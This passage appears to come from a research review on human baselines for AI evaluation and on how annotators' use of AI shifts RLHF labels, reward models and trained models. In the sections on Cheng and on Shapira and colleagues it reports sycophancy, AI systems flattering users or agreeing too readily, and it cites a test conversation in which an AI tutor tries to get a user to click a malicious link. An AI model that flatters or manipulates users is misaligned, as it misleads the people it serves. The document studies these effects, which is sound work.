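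Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people. This definition requires neither a fixed date nor people willing to work without AI. The researchers set it aside because people might keep adding something even to very powerful systems, which may make it a much higher bar. They also think it is easy to misunderstand, because even if people could add no cognitive work, they would still have to use the system to produce things they found worthwhile.

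### Whether people still add anything

A smaller version of the obsolescence test is practical on ordinary tasks. If an AI scores 90% both alone and with professionals, the professionals add nothing to the score. But an AI that scores 40% alone and 40% with people who copy its answers would also pass, even if people score higher without it. The test therefore also needs a score for people working without the AI, or participants who know when to reject its answers.

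Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on such teams, found that they outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the teams scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below whichever of the person and the AI was better. Even if the people had something to contribute, they may have lowered the teams' scores by accepting the AI's mistakes or overruling its correct answers. Results varied greatly between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

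Adding people to an AI system improved results in one recent study but not in another. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock decisions with advice from a language model and a standard optimisation algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, which were people with only the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human expert's predictions about new ventures with the best model's was no improvement on the model alone. The experts and models made their predictions separately, so the study couldn't test whether discussion would have helped.

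In chess, the two milestones appear to have been years apart. *Cyborg evals* reports that computers were better than the best players by 2005, but that a player with a computer still had an advantage over a computer alone until at least 2007. Whether that advantage lasted into the 2010s is disputed, but it had gone by 2017. A comparison with unaided players in 2005 would have missed that people could still improve on a computer's play, which the obsolescence test would have detected.

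### TasteVal's experts and their AI coder

Giving people a specified tool avoids some of these problems, particularly if the tool does only the work that researchers don't want to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used this approach to compare AI models with experts at planning machine-learning research. The benchmark measures how well a person or model designs experiments and interprets results, skills that are part of what researchers call "research taste".

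Each of the eight tasks has a fixed goal, such as making a model score as well as possible on a hidden test. The person or model being evaluated describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The agent is not told whether a human or a model wrote the instructions. The person or model then plans the next experiment. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip or 120 hours overall.

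Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each one to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The experts had the same AI coder and budgets as the models, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

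The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours of computing instead of 40. Its runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' runs cost an average of $9,123. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

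The specified help makes this result easier to interpret. Neither side writes code, so experts who have lost coding skill, or never had much, are not at a disadvantage. But a decline in their ability to plan or interpret experiments would still lower the baseline. The result is weak evidence about whether a laboratory could replace its researchers, because researchers at work can discuss ideas with AI. Repeating the comparison with experts who can do this would show whether they still add anything to the models' judgment.

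Jaffe and Sherburn compare a model's typical run with the best human attempt at each task, which is a stronger reference than a typical expert. Each task had three experts on average. If their results followed a normal distribution, the best of three would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert. The models' figures average six runs per task. Opus 5.5 would probably have had a larger lead over a typical expert.

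Working through an AI coder might also suit a model better than a person who normally writes and inspects their own code. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code, with multipliers of 0.84 and 0.80, but they did not test this with people. The ban on using AI for planning was also harder to enforce than the use of a shared coder. AI monitors checked each experiment description, but an expert could have taken a sound plan from a chatbot without the monitors noticing, which could have made the models' lead look smaller.

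Keeping Opus 4.8 as the specified coder allows comparisons between old and new models, but Opus 4.8 will gradually stop resembling the tools that researchers use. Repeating the human baseline in a few years would also require continued access to it.

### Scales based on whole populations

Experts are a small and unusual group, and another group of experts could give a different result. Romero and colleagues therefore propose a scale based on everyone in the world. A question's difficulty level is

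L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. An AI system's level on each ability would then indicate how rare its performance is among people.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate p. They give a model the question, the share of a known group that answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and the target population. The model then estimates the target population's success rate.

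To check the method, they asked models to predict the results of a whole sample from one part of it, such as its younger members. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions also correlated less closely with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' unadjusted results did (about 0.83), so the adjustment may have made the estimates worse. Extrapolating from a sample to the whole world is harder than either check.

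The spacing of the levels is also uncertain. Romero and colleagues estimated a base of about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, meaning that each step up divides the success rate by that number. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were hardly any harder for people.

Much of the human data predates generative AI, including TIMSS results from 2003 and 2011 and PISA results from 2009, so later dependence on AI could not have affected it. The models' instructions cover differences in age, education, health and forgetting after school, but not AI use. The estimates therefore describe today's population as if AI had not changed anyone's skills. They are better suited to measuring general abilities than to informing decisions about jobs, because an employer choosing between an AI and a lawyer learns little from how most of the world would perform.

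Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a narrower population, adults with at least an upper secondary education, using a sample that is otherwise representative. They would report the percentage of this sample that an AI system outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory and reasoning. An AI would probably rank lower against these adults than against the whole world. Burnell and colleagues also warn that tools can change what a test measures. If an AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure anyone's memory.

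### Baselines from before generative AI

The simplest way to keep dependence on AI from affecting human baselines is to keep using results collected before it could develop. Reusing these baselines costs nothing, and researchers can compare every new AI model with the same human standard. They are the best choice for measuring AI progress on a fixed set of tasks, as long as the original researchers recorded who took part and what help they had, because nobody can check this afterwards.

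Old tasks also stop distinguishing between AI models, because the models eventually get nearly everything right. A human baseline from an easy test can't be reused for the harder test that replaces it. The answers to old tasks may also have entered the models' training data. METR found signs of this when it started AI agents from an early record in the NanoGPT speedrun and the models seemed to know about later solutions. Starting from a recent record reduced that risk but brought in work by AI, which had generated at least one of the 78 records up to that point. METR concluded that a good starting point must be neither too recent nor too old.

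New tasks have no early baseline. In May 2026, METR added a warning that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons would require longer tasks and people to attempt them. *Cyborg evals* points out that such people are expensive and hard to find even without AI dependence. Anyone who attempts those tasks now will do so after several years of widespread AI use, so researchers can choose and record the tools participants have, but they can't measure how long the work would have taken in 2021.

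## Human feedback given with the help of AI

A developer who collects human feedback has to choose between people who work with AI and people who work without it, just as a researcher who measures a baseline does. The people who give feedback or label data are usually called annotators, and AI can affect their work in three ways:

- **Delegation:** An annotator submits an AI's judgment as their own, so no human judgment enters the data.
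- **Anchoring:** An annotator sees an AI's suggestion, and it pulls their own judgment towards it.
- **Lasting change:** Long use of AI has altered what the annotator knows or prefers, so their judgments differ even when no AI is within reach.

A ban on AI prevents delegation and anchoring if annotators obey it, but it doesn't address lasting changes in their judgment. Anchoring is the best documented of the three because researchers can produce it in experiments. The evidence for delegation in commercial training work comes from contractors' accounts and internal documents, which don't show how common it is. Experiments have shown that contact with an AI can shift people's later judgments, but only over short periods.

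### Contractors dismissed for using AI

Cox (2026) reported on September 22, in the 404 Media investigation *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for delegating their work to AI. The tasks of OpenAI's contractors include rating and critiquing ChatGPT's answers, and a project can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

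Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, who stayed anonymous because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. One document bars reviewers, who check other contractors' work, from using AI to assess work or write comments, including AI translation and Grammarly, a writing aid. All three contractors confirmed that reviewers have to work without AI, and two said people had been dismissed for using it. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and "tons" had been caught. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

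Two of the three had worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse. It said that when it confirms someone has used AI to complete a task, it removes them immediately.

The investigation shows that some contractors used AI for work that was supposed to supply human judgment, but not how common this is. "Tons" of people in a workforce of thousands could mean 1% or 20%, and the number of dismissals excludes anyone who wasn't caught. The rates from crowdsourcing platforms don't apply to this kind of work.

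Cox's report also provides no evidence of an effect on any particular model. Any effect would depend partly on what the contractors used AI for. A contractor who picks the better of two answers and then asks a chatbot to polish the explanation still supplies a human preference, unlike one who asks the chatbot which answer is better.

Suppose 55% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and a chatbot always picks B. If a fifth of annotators submit the chatbot's choice, recorded support for A falls to 44%, and B wins. If the chatbot picks A, support for A rises to 64%, and only the margin changes. Delegation is therefore most likely to reverse a result when people are closely divided and the chatbot picks the less popular answer.

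People can also give bad feedback without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, so a competent chatbot's choices would probably have been better.

### Anchoring on suggested labels

Annotators who delegate their work to AI break a rule, but many annotation projects show people AI suggestions on purpose. An AI proposes a label, and a person approves or corrects it. This is meant to be faster than labelling from scratch and to keep a human in control.

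*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such suggestions change the labels. In the main test, online workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme normally counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. The whole experiment had 410 annotators, including those who worked with a second set of conversations or a second AI model.

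| Annotators who had to agree | GPT-4's labels chosen by people who hadn't seen them | GPT-4's labels chosen by people who had seen them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators accepted between two-thirds and four-fifths of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have left out, assuming they kept every label they would have chosen anyway. Marking the suggestions as coming from AI made little difference.

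The suggestions changed what annotators found in the conversations. Without them, annotators found four excerpts in which someone said they had based their vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were shown as plain text.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided human labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Llama 3.1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. A developer who used the assisted labels as a human reference would have reported this rise as a large improvement in the model.

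It is harder to tell whether the assisted labels were worse, because the themes leave room for interpretation and unaided annotators often disagreed about them. Agreement, which researchers often take as a sign of quality, rose when people saw suggestions, but partly because they had all seen the same ones. Annotators also took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per excerpt) than without them (54 seconds), although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the difference.

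*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted errors. Annotators caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the task's rules to spot. People who check AI output may therefore remove its obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones.

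Annotators with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics and were less accurate overall. More than half of the annotators had not taken the attitude survey. Beck and colleagues regard this group as the closest to an ordinary annotation workforce, and it was about as accurate as the AI enthusiasts. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the enthusiasts may explain their results. Still, if people who dislike AI avoid jobs that involve it, those who remain may be the least likely to catch its mistakes.

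Requiring some annotators to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's figure made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of annotators had no clear effect. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment can show who misses an AI's errors and when, but not how many more errors people make than they would without suggestions.

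### Following the AI when it is right and when it is wrong

Accepting an AI suggestion is a problem only if the suggestion is wrong or the developer wanted an independent opinion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., May 2026) compared how people responded to right and wrong suggestions. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. They then tested AI help on questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence, since a developer would most want to send those to a person.

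Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 16-point difference suggests that they had only a limited ability to recognise bad suggestions.

Accuracy is more informative than these adoption rates, which don't measure how often the AI misled people because they also count anyone who would have given the same answer alone.

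| Low-confidence questions | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The suggestions clearly improved accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose slightly, but the increase could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues interpret the pattern as over-reliance. On the questions the model got wrong, participants who adopted its suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because one of the two suggested answers was sometimes right. Those who rejected it were right 28.9% of the time, but they may have known more. The results give good reason to doubt that people will correct an AI's mistakes, but they don't show that its suggestions made people less accurate on average.

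Xu and colleagues call the comparison group unassisted, but its members could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively. The figures in the middle column therefore don't measure unaided performance. If many members consulted a chatbot, the study compared two kinds of AI help.

### Judgments after contact with AI

Hiding an AI's suggestions prevents people from anchoring on them when judging the next item, but people may already have learned from earlier suggestions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested for such learning in experiments with 1,401 people.

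In one experiment, 50 participants repeatedly looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The right answer was "more sad" exactly half the time, but an AI doing the same task chose it about 65% of the time. After each judgment, participants saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

Before interacting with the AI, participants judging faces chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 rounds with the AI, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for the same faces, so they can't have been copying it. People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no such rise, partly because those answers were less biased.

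Contact with AI can also improve judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points raised their estimates by about 2 points. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large relative to the usual variation.

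A third experiment tested a judgment closer to a social opinion. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked a white man 32.4% of the time. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had depicted white men in 85% of cases. Afterwards, they picked a white man 38.2% of the time.

If annotators learn in the same way, reviewing an AI's labels in the morning could affect the labels they assign without it in the afternoon. But Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the changes lasted. People are also unsure of their own answer after a half-second glance at some faces, whereas a lawyer who rates legal advice can compare the AI's answer with years of knowledge.

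AI use may also make annotators worse at noticing errors. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had learned a new library with AI did worst on debugging questions, and annotators can't mark an answer down for a bug they don't find. AI use may also reduce annotators' motivation. Beck and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone.

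There is less evidence about lasting changes in preferences. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues of sycophantic AI, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Sycophancy increased people's trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it. Annotators who come to like flattering answers might also reward them in other models, but the summary doesn't describe any test of this.

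### When AI help improves feedback

The argument for giving annotators AI help is strong despite these risks, because some answers are too long or too technical for a person to check alone. An annotator who can't recognise a false claim may reward whichever answer sounds better, and the model may then learn to sound convincing instead of being right.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied "amplified oversight", the use of AI to strengthen people's supervision of AI. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked annotators to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models was accurate. An AI with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised human accuracy to 80.6%.

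Human verdicts were still useful because they were more accurate than the AI's where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

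The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. Seeing search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's verdict, raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had misjudged, accuracy was 61.5% without this help and 64.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly but fell significantly below the unaided level on those it had misjudged.

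Combining the AI's verdicts with those of people who had seen only the evidence gave the highest overall accuracy, 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the two-point gain over unaided people, because the assisted annotators worked in a later round that was open to people from the earlier ones. By a still later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining unaided people's verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. In that round, the search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy measurably, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Assistance that helps new annotators may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

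Xu and colleagues had much less success when they combined people with AI on a wider range of questions. Accuracy rose from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones. For questions about deception, its confidence gave no useful information. Even helpful annotators can't contribute much without a reasonably reliable measure of when to ask them, which Jain and colleagues had.

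AI help can also replace the question a person is supposed to answer. In a second form of help that Xu and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and asked a person the ones it was unsure about. One item was a conversation in which an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned it into ten questions about gardening topics such as weeds and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method failed on all of the few deception questions in the test. The people involved might have recognised the deception if they had concentrated on the original question.

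### What the annotator is there to provide

Whether AI help spoils a person's judgment depends on why the developer wanted a person to make it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences to train models.

Annotators acting as an extension of the developer apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. Annotators acting as evidence help the developer find out facts, such as whether an answer is true, or what a community believes or prefers. Annotators acting as an authority help decide how the system should behave, as a representative sample of the public, so the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees. The table applies these roles to AI help.

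| What annotators provide | AI help improves it if | AI help spoils it if |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgment | It brings annotators closer to the developer's standards | The AI applies other standards |
| Evidence about a fact | It makes the combined verdict more accurate | Annotators repeat the AI's errors |
| Evidence about a community's views | It helps people understand the question | It draws differing views together |
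| Authority to decide | It informs a decision that people still make | The AI makes or steers the decision |

Extension is the easiest role to combine with AI, because developers can compare the results with their own judgments. An assistant that explained the rules might have helped Beck and colleagues' annotators catch more of the errors they mostly missed.

When feedback is used as evidence about facts, making each annotator more accurate can make their majority verdict less accurate. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Their majority verdict will be right about 84% of the time. If all five start to follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, each becomes more accurate, but the majority is now right only 75% of the time because all five give the same answer.

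Jain and colleagues' annotators seem to have kept much of their independence when they saw only the evidence. On the difficult sentences, individual annotators were right about 75% of the time, and their majority vote was right about 85% of the time. People who see evidence without a verdict can still reach different conclusions, so their mistakes can cancel out.

A developer who wants to know what a community thinks needs to know how much its members disagree. If 30% of people find a joke offensive, but a chatbot persuades everyone who is asked that the joke is harmless, the developer won't learn that percentage. The labels in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment converged similarly, although their annotators were interpreting other people's conversations instead of giving their own opinions.

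AI suggestions are least appropriate when developers ask for human feedback because the people affected by a decision should make it. An annotator can ask a chatbot to explain a medical term and still make the decision. But if the annotator asks which answer is better and accepts the reply, the developer no longer has a decision by a member of the public, even if the chatbot usually predicts people's choices correctly.

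Annotators can fill several roles in a single comparison. When they choose between two answers about a medicine, they may be judging both whether the dose is right and whether the tone is kind. Coyne recommends separating such questions and designing a process for each. A developer could then give annotators search results to check the dose and ask them to judge the tone without AI.

### How stable preferences are without AI

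Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no preferences of their own for AI to distort, which challenges an assumption behind everything above. According to decades of survey research, people answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and many form a preference only when asked for one.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two sets of human feedback, PRISM and PluriHarms, both scored out of 100. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs from PRISM and 36% of those from PluriHarms. Some of these differences may have been reasonable, because some pairs weren't identical in meaning. Even for pairs of PluriHarms prompts that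 the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. The study's main text doesn't mention whether annotators used AI, so some may have used it when giving their judgments.

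These results are a good reason not to treat unaided feedback as a fixed truth that AI distorts, but a weaker reason to ignore AI's influence. If people's moods push some scores up and others down, the errors partly cancel out when a developer averages the scores. If many annotators use the same chatbot, it can push all their scores in the same direction, and collecting more scores won't remove that error.

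Inconsistent annotators can also skew ratings in one direction when they work without AI. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

People with weak preferences may also be the easiest to anchor, since they have little reason to resist a plausible suggestion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking annotators the same question more than once and giving less weight to those whose answers vary. An annotator with weak preferences could pass this test by copying a chatbot that always gives the same answer, so AI use could make their data look more reliable.

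## How altered judgments change the models trained on them

Random errors mostly average out over the thousands of comparisons in a reward model's training data, but errors that annotators pick up from the same chatbot remain. Later stages of training can amplify them.

### From recorded choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

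P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 0.41 for A gives 60% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Developers adjust the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If a share p of the labels favour A, the best-fitting value of r_A − r_B is log(p / (1 − p)).

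Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A to answer B, while a chatbot picks A 90% of the time. If 30% of the labels come from the chatbot, A's recorded share is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90% = 55%, and the reward model learns to rank A above B. If 30% of the human labels are instead flipped at random, A's share is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%. The reward model then still ranks B above A, as most people do, but by a smaller margin.

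| Source of the labels | Share for A | Learned lead of A over B | Chance that A wins among 101 labels | Chance that A wins among 1,001 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 40% | −0.41 | 2% | Below 0.1% |
| 30% from the chatbot | 55% | +0.20 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 30% flipped at random | 46% | −0.16 | 21% | 0.6% |

Collecting more labels corrects the random error but makes the chatbot's error more certain. Random flips don't reverse the expected ranking if they affect fewer than half of the labels. In this example, the chatbot reverses the ranking once it supplies more than a fifth of the labels.

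*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to annotators whose judgment shifts under stress. It adds that annotators who share working conditions may make correlated judgments. In its example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and their labels contain only as much information as those of about 48 independent annotators. The correlation doesn't change the average error but makes it harder to measure. The paper proposes a hypothesis and has no data showing that stress affects preference labels.

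Having annotators use different chatbots may add little protection, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

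Developers often collect AI labels on purpose because they are cheap, and these labels are not necessarily bad. Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". Some research has found it best to send difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to AI. If an annotator secretly copies a chatbot whose preferences the developer would have accepted, the developer has overpaid but the model may be no worse. Copying does more harm on comparisons that the developer sent to people because it didn't trust an AI to judge them.

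### How training amplifies a small shift

When developers train the main model on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, with ideal training, changing the difference between two answers' rewards by Δr multiplies the odds that the model gives one rather than the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If altered labels raise the share of recorded judgments favouring an answer from 50% to 53%, Δr is 0.12. With a λ of 0.1, the odds that the model gives that answer rather than the alternative are then 3.3 times what they would have been with unaltered labels.

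In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested this kind of amplification using questions in which the user states or implies a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the correcting ones.

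The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic when the rewards favoured agreement, and less sycophantic when they favoured correction.

The study did not examine whether annotators' use of AI had caused the bias, and people may favour agreeable answers without using a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues regard their results as support for feedback from AI or explicit rules, which could avoid human biases. Annotators' use of chatbots could improve the data or make the bias worse, depending on whether the chatbots flatter less or more than people do.

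### Reward models trained on flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured how many wrong preference labels reward models can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), on each version of the data.

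Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 test pairs with their original labels. This difference halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of the training labels were flipped, and for Gemma when 32.6% were. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels contained no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

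The Bradley-Terry rule helps explain why the two measures differ. Randomly flipping labels pulls each recorded preference towards 50%, which shrinks the difference in reward without changing its direction, and accuracy depends only on the direction. For close comparisons, the rule implies that flipping 25% of labels would halve the difference, and Wu's two results fall on either side of that figure.

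Many of a model's decisions can change even when its accuracy falls only slightly. With 10% of labels flipped, DeBERTa preferred a different answer from the version trained on the original labels in 11% of test pairs, although some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs. With 50% flipped, it tended to give longer answers higher rewards, so even then its scores were not random.

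Errors on close calls did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward, the signal almost disappeared, and DeBERTa reversed its preference in 40% of test pairs. When Wu flipped the 30% with the largest differences, most of the signal remained, and DeBERTa reversed its preference in 23%. If annotators turn to a chatbot mainly when they can't decide, they will use it most on the pairs where errors do the most damage.

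Wu also tested whether the damaged reward models could still pick good answers. Another model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest from between 1 and 64 of them. Wu then scored these choices with the reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing from 64 answers improved this score by 0.335 when the labels were intact and by effectively nothing when half were flipped. Yet every damaged reward model gave its own choices higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought that selection was working.

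All the errors in these experiments came from deliberately flipped labels, and none of the labels came from annotators using AI. Labels copied from a chatbot are often correct, and their errors tend to be biased in the same direction, so the figures of 16.3% and 32.6% don't show how much AI use a reward model can tolerate. The accuracy test may work even less well for copied labels. Wu's test labels were unaltered, but if a developer's test labels came from the same annotators as its training labels, a reward model could score well by predicting the chatbot's preferences.

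Large errors have gone unnoticed in real data. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI preferences. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but nobody noticed it until someone inspected the data by hand, months after its release.

### Whether annotators notice a changed choice

Wu tested whether 50 people on Prolific would notice when a choice presented as theirs wasn't, a situation similar to that of annotators who let an AI fill in their choices. The study used a method from psychology called choice blindness. Each person compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. Four times, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it.

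Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. But their explanations suggest that they hadn't always adopted the substitute answer. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation matched the answer they had originally chosen, and in 21% it matched the substitute. Most of the others were too vague to tell. Language models first sorted these explanations, and people later did some checks by hand.

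The page showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to notice than on a screen that displays both. The experiment also didn't involve AI help. Its results give reason to doubt that a final check by the annotator would catch wrong labels, but they don't show how often people approve an AI's choice that they wouldn't have made themselves.

Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models. When told that they had chosen the other answer, nine almost always objected, and the remaining six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. But under mild pressure, when Wu said the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. If an annotator tells a chatbot which answer they like, the chatbot may therefore just repeat their opinion. The label would still reflect a human preference, but the chatbot's agreement would be almost useless as a check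 on it.

### Preference leakage

Copied AI work can also distort a model's evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where one language model writes the training data for a second, the student, and the first model or a closely related model then judges the student's answers. The student learns some of the first model's habits, and the judge may reward those habits regardless of the answers' quality.

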